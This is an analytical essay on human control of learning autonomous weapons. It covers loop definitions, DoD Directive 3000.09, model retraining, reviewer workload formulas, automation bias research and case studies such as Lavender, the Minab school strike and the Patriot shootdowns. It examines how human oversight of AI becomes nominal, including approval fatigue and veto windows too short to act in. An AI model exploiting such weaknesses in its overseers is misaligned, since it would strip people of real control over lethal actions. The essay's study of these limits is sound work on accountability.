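# Human Final Authority over Autonomous Systems That Learn

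## What it means to keep a human in the loop

Human final authority over an autonomous system is a person's power to authorise, refuse, stop or undo what the system does, with the time and information needed to use that power. Armed forces and governments promise this authority over weapons and other machines that work without step-by-step direction, usually with the phrase "a human in the loop". The phrase comes from control engineering. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) traces it to a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with and without a person in them.

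Many of these machines now learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and that behaviour can change whenever a developer retrains the model. A general who promises that a human has the last word may therefore be making any of three promises, and an army can keep one while breaking another: that someone approves each strike, that someone approved the trained ability before the machines were deployed, or that someone set the area and hours in which the machines act alone.

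Discussion tends to start from American definitions, partly because international forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The American definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a first version from 2012. The wording may change, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a presidential memorandum ordering an updated text. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the order to June 5, 2026, with a deadline of 90 days.

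### From detecting an object to using force

Soldiers call the steps between noticing something and hitting it the kill chain. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) divides the chain into identifying, tracking and engaging a target. A finer division shows better where a person can stand:

1. A sensor detects an object.
2. Software or a person tracks it as it moves.
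3. Software or a person identifies it, as a tank, say, or a lorry.
4. Software or a person selects it, which means marking it out for attack.
5. The weapon fires, or the drone begins its dive.
6. Guidance carries the munition to the object.

A weapon with a human in the loop does not fire until a person approves. A weapon with a human on the loop fires unless a person watching it intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the individual attack; jamming, for example, may have cut the radio link. DiNapoli takes these three labels from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on robots that select targets and deliver force. In practice, "in" and "on" differ when the person does nothing. If the operator has fallen asleep, only the weapon with a human on the loop will fire.

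The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes current practice as a human initiating actions and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

The labels also depend on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers the whole job of driving, including the choice to switch the system on, but on the loop if it covers only keeping speed and distance, which the driver monitors. The same problem arises with weapons. Frank Kendall, as US Air Force Secretary, described a pilot "calling plays" for a formation of uncrewed combat aircraft. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives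 only the initial order as out of the loop, whereas the jurist James Baker argues that a human is always in it somewhere, since a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Baker's definition is a poor test because every weapon would pass it. DiNapoli would drop the metaphor, but it is probably still useful when tied to one particular action, such as one strike on one target.

### Who selects the target

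The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 does not use the term "in the loop", although a defence official in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* credits it with keeping a human operator in the loop. The department instead classifies weapons by who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Switchblade 600 is an example. It is a loitering munition, a small drone that can circle over an area before diving into a target. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted earlier versions themselves and gave up control only at the final dive, when onboard guidance could pursue the selected target even if the data link dropped.

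An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s without an operator choosing the particular radar.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone this way, as having an "operator on the loop".

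A supervised weapon is still an autonomous weapon, even though its operator can veto an attack, because the machine selects the targets. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person selects the targets, even when software acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator, ranks the ones the operator has selected, times the shot and guides the weapon to its target.

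The word "intended" makes a weapon's category depend on its use as well as its engineering. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final decision once an Altius drone has identified a potential target. A drone that could run the whole mission by itself therefore reportedly operates as a semi-autonomous weapon, and a change of procedure might be enough to make it an autonomous one.

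It is less clear how narrowly an operator must select targets. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the Department of Defense excludes general classes or types of target, such as one model of tank. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the Directive leaves it unclear whether anyone has selected those tanks.

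Sources disagree about how autonomous the most advanced fielded weapon is. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U an autonomous loitering munition, and the drone can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but the same paper also says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The disagreement is partly about definitions. CSIS means a machine that takes a goal and works out its own route, navigation, target and manner of attack. The Pentagon's test requires only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself. The Harpy did that three decades ago by homing on radar signals, which requires no learning.

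Target selection can also happen outside the weapon. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to hundreds of drones can select targets in the sense the Directive describes, and that the definition should expressly cover such software.

### How a machine learns a skill, and how the skill changes

Recognising a tank by sight is harder than homing on a radar signal, because nobody can write down rules that cover every tank in every light and under every kind of camouflage. Developers therefore train software to do it. An invented example gives a sense of scale. An army has 200 armed patrol drones, and the software on each one flags six objects an hour as armoured vehicles. The developer issues a new version of the model every 14 days. Together the drones produce 1,200 flags an hour, or one every three seconds. If they flew round the clock, each version would produce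 403,200 flags before it was replaced.

To make the skill, the developer collects aerial images, and people label each one as showing an armoured vehicle or not. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes an image $x$ and returns a score $f_\theta(x)$ between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. At first the scores are worthless. The training program compares each score with the label, computes the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it:

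$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the average error over the images, $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. After many such steps, the scores mostly agree with the labels. The developer then tests the model on images kept out of training and picks a threshold $t$, so that the drone flags an object when $f_\theta(x) \geq t$. With a lower threshold, the drone misses fewer tanks but flags more tractors, and the developer makes that trade-off long before any operator looks at a screen.

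A system can learn other skills, such as evasive flying, by trial and error. A simulator scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. With either method, no line of code defines a tank or a good manoeuvre, so a reviewer can measure how well the skill performs on test cases but cannot read it as they would a rule.

Once training ends, the developer can freeze the model so that its parameters don't change in use. The same image then gets the same score on the first day and on the fourteenth, however many objects the drone has seen in between. The model's errors also stay the same, so if it mistakes a particular view of a combine harvester for a tank, it will do so on all 200 drones whenever that view appears.

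Retraining means training the model again, usually at a development site and perhaps with images from the past two weeks, and releasing the result as a new version. Because training can shift any parameter, version 8 may treat some vehicles differently from version 7 even though nobody intended it to. The Department of Defense expects this sort of revision and requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

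Online learning takes place on the machine during use. Two drones that took off with the same version of a model could therefore land with different versions, and neither would match the one the testers had examined.

In a fleet update, the developer sends one software or model version to many machines at about the same time. The update may involve no retraining, as when it repairs the navigation code. An army can also retrain a model without a fleet update, by trying the new version on two drones first. In the invented army, the models stay frozen between releases, and each new version goes to all 200 drones.

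### What a person can have authority over

None of the loop labels guarantees that the person contributes anything. DiNapoli objects that the metaphor sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement, so someone who presses a "fire" button every time a red light comes on counts as being in the loop. His hard case is C-RAM, a US Army gun system that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do it that some writers would put the operator out of the loop. The definition of final authority includes time and information because an operator without them can do little more than press a button.

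A person can have some of the four powers in the definition without having the others. Authorising means that nothing happens until a person agrees. Refusing means that the machine does not go ahead after a person says no, even if a timer runs out. Stopping applies to an action already under way, so it requires a working link and enough time to use it. A supervisor on the loop can stop an attack without having authorised it. A crew that sends a weapon beyond radio range has authorised the mission but cannot stop it afterwards.

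A developer can undo a software release by reinstalling the previous version, but this does not reverse anything the drones did in the meantime, and nobody can undo a strike. For autonomous weapons that go through its senior review, the Department of Defense instead asks for a demonstration, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Each power also has to apply to something. In action approval, a person decides on one action. An operator in the invented army looks at a flagged object and approves or refuses a strike on it. That decision doesn't settle whether the software is good at flagging targets. The operator judges only what the software put on the screen, and never sees the tank that scored just under the threshold. The decision also can't account for what happens between approval and impact, as with the formation that scattered.

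Skill approval is a decision that a learned ability is good enough to use. The skill then runs many times without further approval. Whoever approves version 7 accepts an error rate but does not decide about particular objects. If testers accept one false flag in a hundred, the fleet produces 12 false flags an hour, and no one has considered any of them. The approval also does not cover version 8, so controlling the skill includes controlling changes to it. The White House memorandum touches on this by directing agencies to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which American troops depend.

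In boundary setting, people decide in advance where, when, for how long and against what a system may act. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or get further input from the operator. Suppose the invented army's commander lets the drones attack armoured vehicles in one valley until dawn. A drone can check the time with a clock and its position with a satellite receiver, but it has only its learned skill to identify an armoured vehicle. If it mistakes something else for one and attacks it, the drone crosses the boundary and nothing on board detects the error. Within the boundary, the drones also choose which armoured vehicles to attack and in what order.

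This last arrangement would make the drones autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, because "armoured vehicles" is a general class and no operator has selected a target. If an operator selected each vehicle before a drone attacked it, the same drones running the same model would be semi-autonomous.

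## Approving each action before it happens

Suppose the invented army requires action approval for every strike. Most officials seem to mean this kind of approval when they promise that a human will make the final decision.

An approval is a decision only if the operator would have rejected a wrong target. To do that, the operator needs enough time to examine the case, some information that does not come from the machine, and the competence to interpret it. Without independent information, the operator can check only whether the machine's outputs are consistent with each other. The operator must also be free to refuse, which means that a refusal stops the strike and does not bring the operator much worse consequences than an approval would.

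An army could test most of this in an exercise. Its staff would slip known false targets into the queue and measure the share that reviewers refuse, as airport security services do when they add fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If reviewers refuse a larger share when they get twice as long, they had been short of time. If they refuse a larger share when they get a second sensor feed, they had been short of information. Freedom to refuse is harder to test this way, because people are rarely punished for delaying an exercise.

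### How many reviewers the drones need

The army's 200 drones raise 1,200 alerts an hour. If $N$ is the number of alerts an hour and a proper review takes $\tau$ minutes, the number of reviewers on duty has to be

$$R = \frac{N\tau}{60}$$

At five minutes an alert, that makes 100 reviewers. Three eight-hour shifts would take 300 people, which is more people than drones.

Armies buy such drones partly to need fewer people, so suppose only ten reviewers are on duty. Each now gets 120 alerts an hour, which leaves 30 seconds per alert. In that time, a reviewer can study the drone's picture but probably can't call the unit on the next ridge to ask what it sees.

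Now let $e$ be the share of alerts that are wrong and $c$ the catch rate. The number of wrong alerts that reviewers approve each hour is

$$M = Ne(1-c)$$

If 10% of alerts are wrong, the drones send 120 wrong alerts an hour. Reviewers who catch 80% of them let 24 through, and reviewers who catch 20% let 96 through. If we assume for simplicity that reviewers approve every correct alert, 2.2% of the strikes approved by the careful reviewers are wrong, compared with 8.2% for the careless ones and 10% with no reviewers at all. An army with the careless reviewers could still truthfully say that a human had approved every strike.

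These catch rates are assumptions. The arithmetic doesn't show how fast $c$ falls as the time shrinks from five minutes to 30 seconds, so an army that relies on action approval should measure it.

The army could restore the five minutes by raising the model's threshold until the drones send only 120 alerts an hour, but they would then fail to report many real tanks. It could let 1,080 alerts an hour lapse unreviewed, which is safe for bystanders but would frustrate a commander under attack. Or it could have the software sort the alerts so that reviewers spend their time on those with middling scores. This may use reviewers' time more efficiently, but they would give the least attention to a combine harvester that the model confidently mistakes for a tank.

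A more accurate model helps less than one might expect. If 1% of alerts are wrong, each of the ten reviewers sees 120 alerts an hour, about one of them wrong. Someone who has just approved a hundred good targets expects the next one to be good too, and this habit is hard to train away because the expectation is nearly always right.

In an April 2026 policy paper, ARI, an American AI policy advocacy group, asks Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that without a few seconds to process what is happening, an operator can end up approving engagements without judging them. That seems right, but five seconds is a very low minimum. Two reviewers could clear all 1,200 of the fleet's alerts at six seconds each and still comply.

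### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubt. Reviewers with this bias will miss errors even when they have time to find them.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in a national security scenario. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from an AI decision aid and others from a human analyst, whose competence was described differently to different participants. They could then keep or change their answers.

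People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the adviser was described. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short familiarisation course could leave a reviewer with about the level of knowledge at which people over-rely on AI most.

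The experiment's result may not hold for soldiers, because the participants were members of the public and nobody died if they misjudged an aircraft. But the experiment may also understate the problem in the hypothetical army, where a reviewer sees the machine's answer first. The participants formed their own judgment before they saw the advice.

A 2025 preprint by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

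The trial was small and used written cases. But the physicians knew their subject, had been taught about AI, were free to ignore its advice, and had over twelve minutes per case. A reviewer with thirty seconds is unlikely to do better. No group worked without AI, so the trial shows that bad advice does harm, but not whether physicians would do better with no advice.

Software developers who use AI coding agents often have to approve an action before the agent takes it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects research on how this affects them. Users who face repeated prompts develop what several of the cited works call approval fatigue, and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts by treating the agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes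 its tests.

A developer who judges an agent by the agent's own plan lacks the outside information needed to check it, however long the review takes. Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An army with time to spare could counter this simply by having reviewers look at the raw image and commit to an answer before they see the machine's.

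Reviewers' competence can also decay. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who oversee AI agents are losing skills and vigilance in the same way. Their position paper relies partly on developers' own reports, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size. It still suggests that a reviewer may catch a smaller share of a system's mistakes six months into a war than on the first day.

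None of this research measured soldiers approving real strikes. For that, there are only accounts from two wars, both of them incomplete.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used several AI-enabled systems in Gaza. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a Centre for European Policy paper, names Gospel, which recommended places to bomb, and Lavender, which identified people as targets. It says human operators hold formal authority to approve or veto every target these systems generate. The dispute is over how the operators used that authority.

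The main allegations come from an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved the list for broad use.

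The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it is lawful.

Part of the contradiction may be about words, since software that cross-references sources and produces a ranking could be "a database" to a spokesman and "an AI" to the officer who uses it. The rest is about practice, because a rule can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The military could answer the allegation with logs showing how long each review took and how many targets officers refused. The officers' account is also hard to check because they are anonymous, and the testimony of six people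 cannot show how every unit worked.

If the account is accurate, what the officer checked was a bigger problem than how little time the check took. The error that mattered was marking a man who was not a militant. Confirming that the target is male would catch almost none of these errors, even if the officer spent an hour on it.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or less than three working days for ten officers. At five minutes each, the review would have taken the same officers nearly eight weeks, and even five minutes is probably far too short to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group.

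The 90% figure is less well supported than its frequent repetition suggests. Küsters and Conradie cite the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey as saying that only around 90% of the identified targets were legitimate, but this probably repeats the officers' figure. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as a correct identification.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts are higher. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at one point blamed Iran. But the research group Bellingcat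 authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

The American military's main AI tool in the campaign against Iran was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data in one interface. Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

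Most of what is known about the error at Minab comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unreleased investigation to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019, an American analyst recorded changes to the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff loaded the site into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

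NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But an image that old would date from about 2019, when the school's walls and pitch were already visible from space. The imagery may have been older than reported, or it may have shown the building and nobody recognised it as a school. Only the second would be a failure by the person looking at the image.

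The Los Angeles Times lists the people who traditionally handle a target on its way to a strike: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. This looks like a strong safeguard. If $k$ people check a target independently and each would catch a given error with probability $p$, the chance that the error survives is

$$(1-p)^k$$

If six people each have an even chance of catching an error, and their checks are independent, the error survives one time in 64. But if all six look at the same wrong database entry, they are repeating one check. Maven now sits between the original intelligence and the later stages of review, which probably makes it easier for a single wrong entry to reach everyone.

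Independent information about the school was easy to find. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that the school had its own website and was active on social media. But most of the staff who might have looked for this information were gone. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of those teams reviewed the site. Such a review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have exposed the mistake.

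Time was also short, but not for the same reason as in the invented army, where a drone may lose a moving tank within minutes. The school had stood in the same place for years. According to the officials, the administration compressed the schedule by demanding an overwhelming first strike, and much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes in Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Yet 125 people could spend an hour checking each of 1,000 fixed targets in one eight-hour working day. That is a modest amount of work when preparing for a war, so it is hard to blame the cursory review on the number of targets alone.

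The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The investigators could not say where the expectation came from. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts can be true, since Maven may have worked as the contract specified while its users believed it was making checks that nobody had asked for.

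Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already found some. This could help a great deal, but it could also make the earlier mistake easier to repeat, because staff now have more reason to expect Maven to find the errors.

The reporting does not support the claim that Claude, an Anthropic language model that the military used inside Maven, identified the school as a target. Many early accounts blamed Claude, and Küsters and Conradie write that the claim "appears increasingly certain". According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently had no decisive role. Military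 Times describes Claude as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications, which would be a serious role, but nobody has shown that it did either for this school. In a later test by the start-up Vals, a newer Claude model marked the school as a target in 69% of trials with real satellite photographs. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* acknowledges that the test cannot establish what happened in February.

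There is good evidence that an outdated entry put the school on the list, and fairly good though anonymous evidence that reliance on AI made people less likely to notice the error. It is not known whether any AI component raised the school's priority, what the reviewers saw on their screens, how long they looked, or whether anyone felt able to object. More than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked in March whether a human had verified the target, and the Pentagon has not publicly answered. Its report has been nearly complete for months, but officials intend to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

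### Whether people do better without the machine

Defenders of AI-assisted targeting can correctly reply that people make these mistakes without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases did not show the embassy's new address. That error was close to the Minab failure and happened long before Maven. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

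Soldiers on the spot make mistakes too. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos had a trained team, sources that agreed, and good reason to be careful. The sources may have been less independent than they seemed, since soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near are likely to mistake any movement for the enemy.

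Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat, but he thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. Unlike software that proposes targets, such software gives the reviewer possible reasons not to fire. If the reviewer ignores them, the result is no worse than it would have been without the software.

Accuracy figures do not settle the argument either way. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, which counts against letting the software decide alone. ARI calls Maven the clearest available example of automated target recognition improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors, but gives no figure. The relevant measure for action approval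 is a soldier's accuracy with Maven's suggestion on the screen. That could be higher than 84% if the two make different mistakes and the soldier knows when to overrule the software, or lower if the soldier defers to it.

A fair comparison would use past cases in which investigators have since established what the target was. Researchers would randomly assign trained reviewers to work with or without the machine's recommendation, and would run the machine alone on the same cases. They would count missed targets as well as wrong approvals, because a reviewer could avoid all wrong approvals by refusing every strike. They would repeat the test with time limits of 30 seconds, five minutes and an hour per decision, since the machine's advantage may depend on how rushed the reviewers are.

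Even that would leave out the effect of volume. Suppose unaided staff approve 100 strikes a day and get 10% wrong, while staff with AI approve 1,000 and get 5% wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong strikes rises from 10 a day to 50. Whether this is worse depends on what the additional strikes achieve and whether the army would otherwise have used cruder means for the same purpose. To settle the matter, one would therefore need to compare civilian deaths with and without AI when the army reaches the same military objective under the same rules about acceptable harm.

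Küsters and Conradie say that there is no evidence of AI-enabled targeting reducing civilian casualties and that the available evidence suggests the opposite. The first claim is probably fair, but the second is hard to establish from Gaza. The officers in the *+972* report also said that the army had loosened its limits on how many civilians a strike could kill, so the software's contribution can't be inferred from a high death toll alone. Neither the American nor the Israeli military appears to have published a comparison that separates the software's effect from that of looser limits. The Pentagon could run such a comparison in a laboratory without waiting for another war, and include the Minab file among the cases.

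## Watching and overriding: supervision with a veto

An army that can't find 100 reviewers can instead let each drone attack unless somebody objects. The reviewers then become supervisors on the loop. They can still refuse any strike, so a minister might describe both arrangements in the same words. But if nobody reaches an alert, the drone attacks, and the log doesn't show whether the supervisor agreed with the strike or was busy with another screen.

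The veto window runs from the moment a supervisor could first know what the machine is about to do until the last moment at which a command can prevent it. In that time, the supervisor has to notice the pending attack, understand it, decide, and get a command through. If $W$ is the length of the window, the veto works only when

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{command}} < W$$

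Suppose a drone announces each attack 30 seconds ahead. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to notice, 12 to understand, 5 to decide and 2 to send the command has one second to spare. If the supervisor first spends two seconds finishing something else, the veto arrives too late to stop the attack. If the drone had to wait for approval instead, the same delay may lose the army a target. Designers could give the supervisor more time by having the drone announce its attacks earlier, but the supervisor would then be judging older information.

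Making a veto easier to enter would help little. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time a person spends on one of several robots into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, solving the problem and entering the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part.

Operators may take longer to notice a problem than to solve it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Three used a version that armed and fired automatically unless they vetoed within 30 seconds, and the others used less automated versions. Across all versions, an aircraft waited 264 seconds on average when the operator had overlooked its problem. Once an operator turned to a problem, solving it took 82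 seconds.

The sample was tiny, the times varied widely, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission. Many of the problems concerned routes and schedules, so the result doesn't mean that people take four minutes to notice a red box that signals a coming shot. But a supervisor who hasn't noticed that an aircraft is off course is poorly prepared to judge, in 30 seconds, whether it should fire.

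### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time, $T_N$, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, $T_I$, is how long a person needs to put it right. The fan-out is

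$$F = \frac{T_N}{T_I} + 1$$

If a drone can run alone for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, a supervisor can deal with one drone, spend a minute on each of nine others, and return to the first just as it needs help again. One person can therefore supervise ten drones, so the fleet of 200 needs 20 people.

That leaves the supervisor busy every minute of the shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, one person handles seven drones and the fleet needs 29 people. Cummings and Mitchell also add the time a machine spends waiting for attention, $T_W$:

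$$F = \frac{T_N}{T_I + T_W} + 1$$

With an average wait of one minute, the fan-out drops to 5.5. Rounded down, that is five drones per person, so the army needs 40 people. In the experiment, accounting for the waits reduced predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, with the smallest reduction in the version with the veto.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried leaving simulated robots alone until they stopped making progress, but this consistently gave too high a figure because people stepped in earlier, when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could handle.

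By contrast, the Carnegie Mellon thesis *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. It also finds that the order in which a person attends to the robots affects how large the team can be. Much of the difference may arise because the thesis relies on mathematics and simulation, while Perkins and colleagues' model includes the operator's judgement of the robots. An army would be wise to plan on the lower figure.

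Weapons pose a more basic difficulty. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate their formula with a robot that stops when it meets a tree, so neglecting it wastes time. A drone with permission to fire carries on when neglected. Its neglect time should measure how long it can run before it does something the supervisor would want to stop. Nobody can tell this from the drone's progress, because a drone attacking a combine harvester by mistake may be performing perfectly by every measure on the screen.

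### When every drone needs help at once

The fan-out calculation assumes that drones need help at different times. If the enemy jams satellite navigation across the whole area while the army's radio links still work, all 200 drones lose their position at once, and each of the 20 supervisors has ten drones waiting. The first drone in each queue gets attention immediately, the last waits nine minutes, and the average wait is four and a half minutes.

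How much this matters depends on what the drones do while they wait. If each has announced an attack that will begin in two minutes, a supervisor can deal with two before the other eight attack. Across the fleet, 160 attacks go ahead without review. Reaching every drone in time would take 100 supervisors, which is five times the number the formula gives and as many as the army needed to review every alert for five minutes.

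Drones that share a model can also fail at the same time without any jamming. If the enemy introduces a camouflage net that the model handles badly, every drone that flies over one may make the same mistake within the same few minutes.

Waymo's driverless taxis had a surge of this kind in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across the city. The cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request a confirmation check before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog and, in some cases, delays that added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software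 fault. That seems right, since a company can foresee that a blackout will affect many cars at once and staff for it.

According to Koopman, autonomous vehicles generally stop and request remote help when they are uncertain. A backlog of unanswered requests therefore leaves cars stopped in the road, where they can block an ambulance. In a fleet of armed drones under a veto, the same backlog would lead to strikes, because each drone proceeds unless a human objects.

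### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot followed programmed rules and did not learn, but the incidents are unusually well documented and show what can happen during a veto window.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, warned colleagues in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

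Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and the missile killed both men on board.

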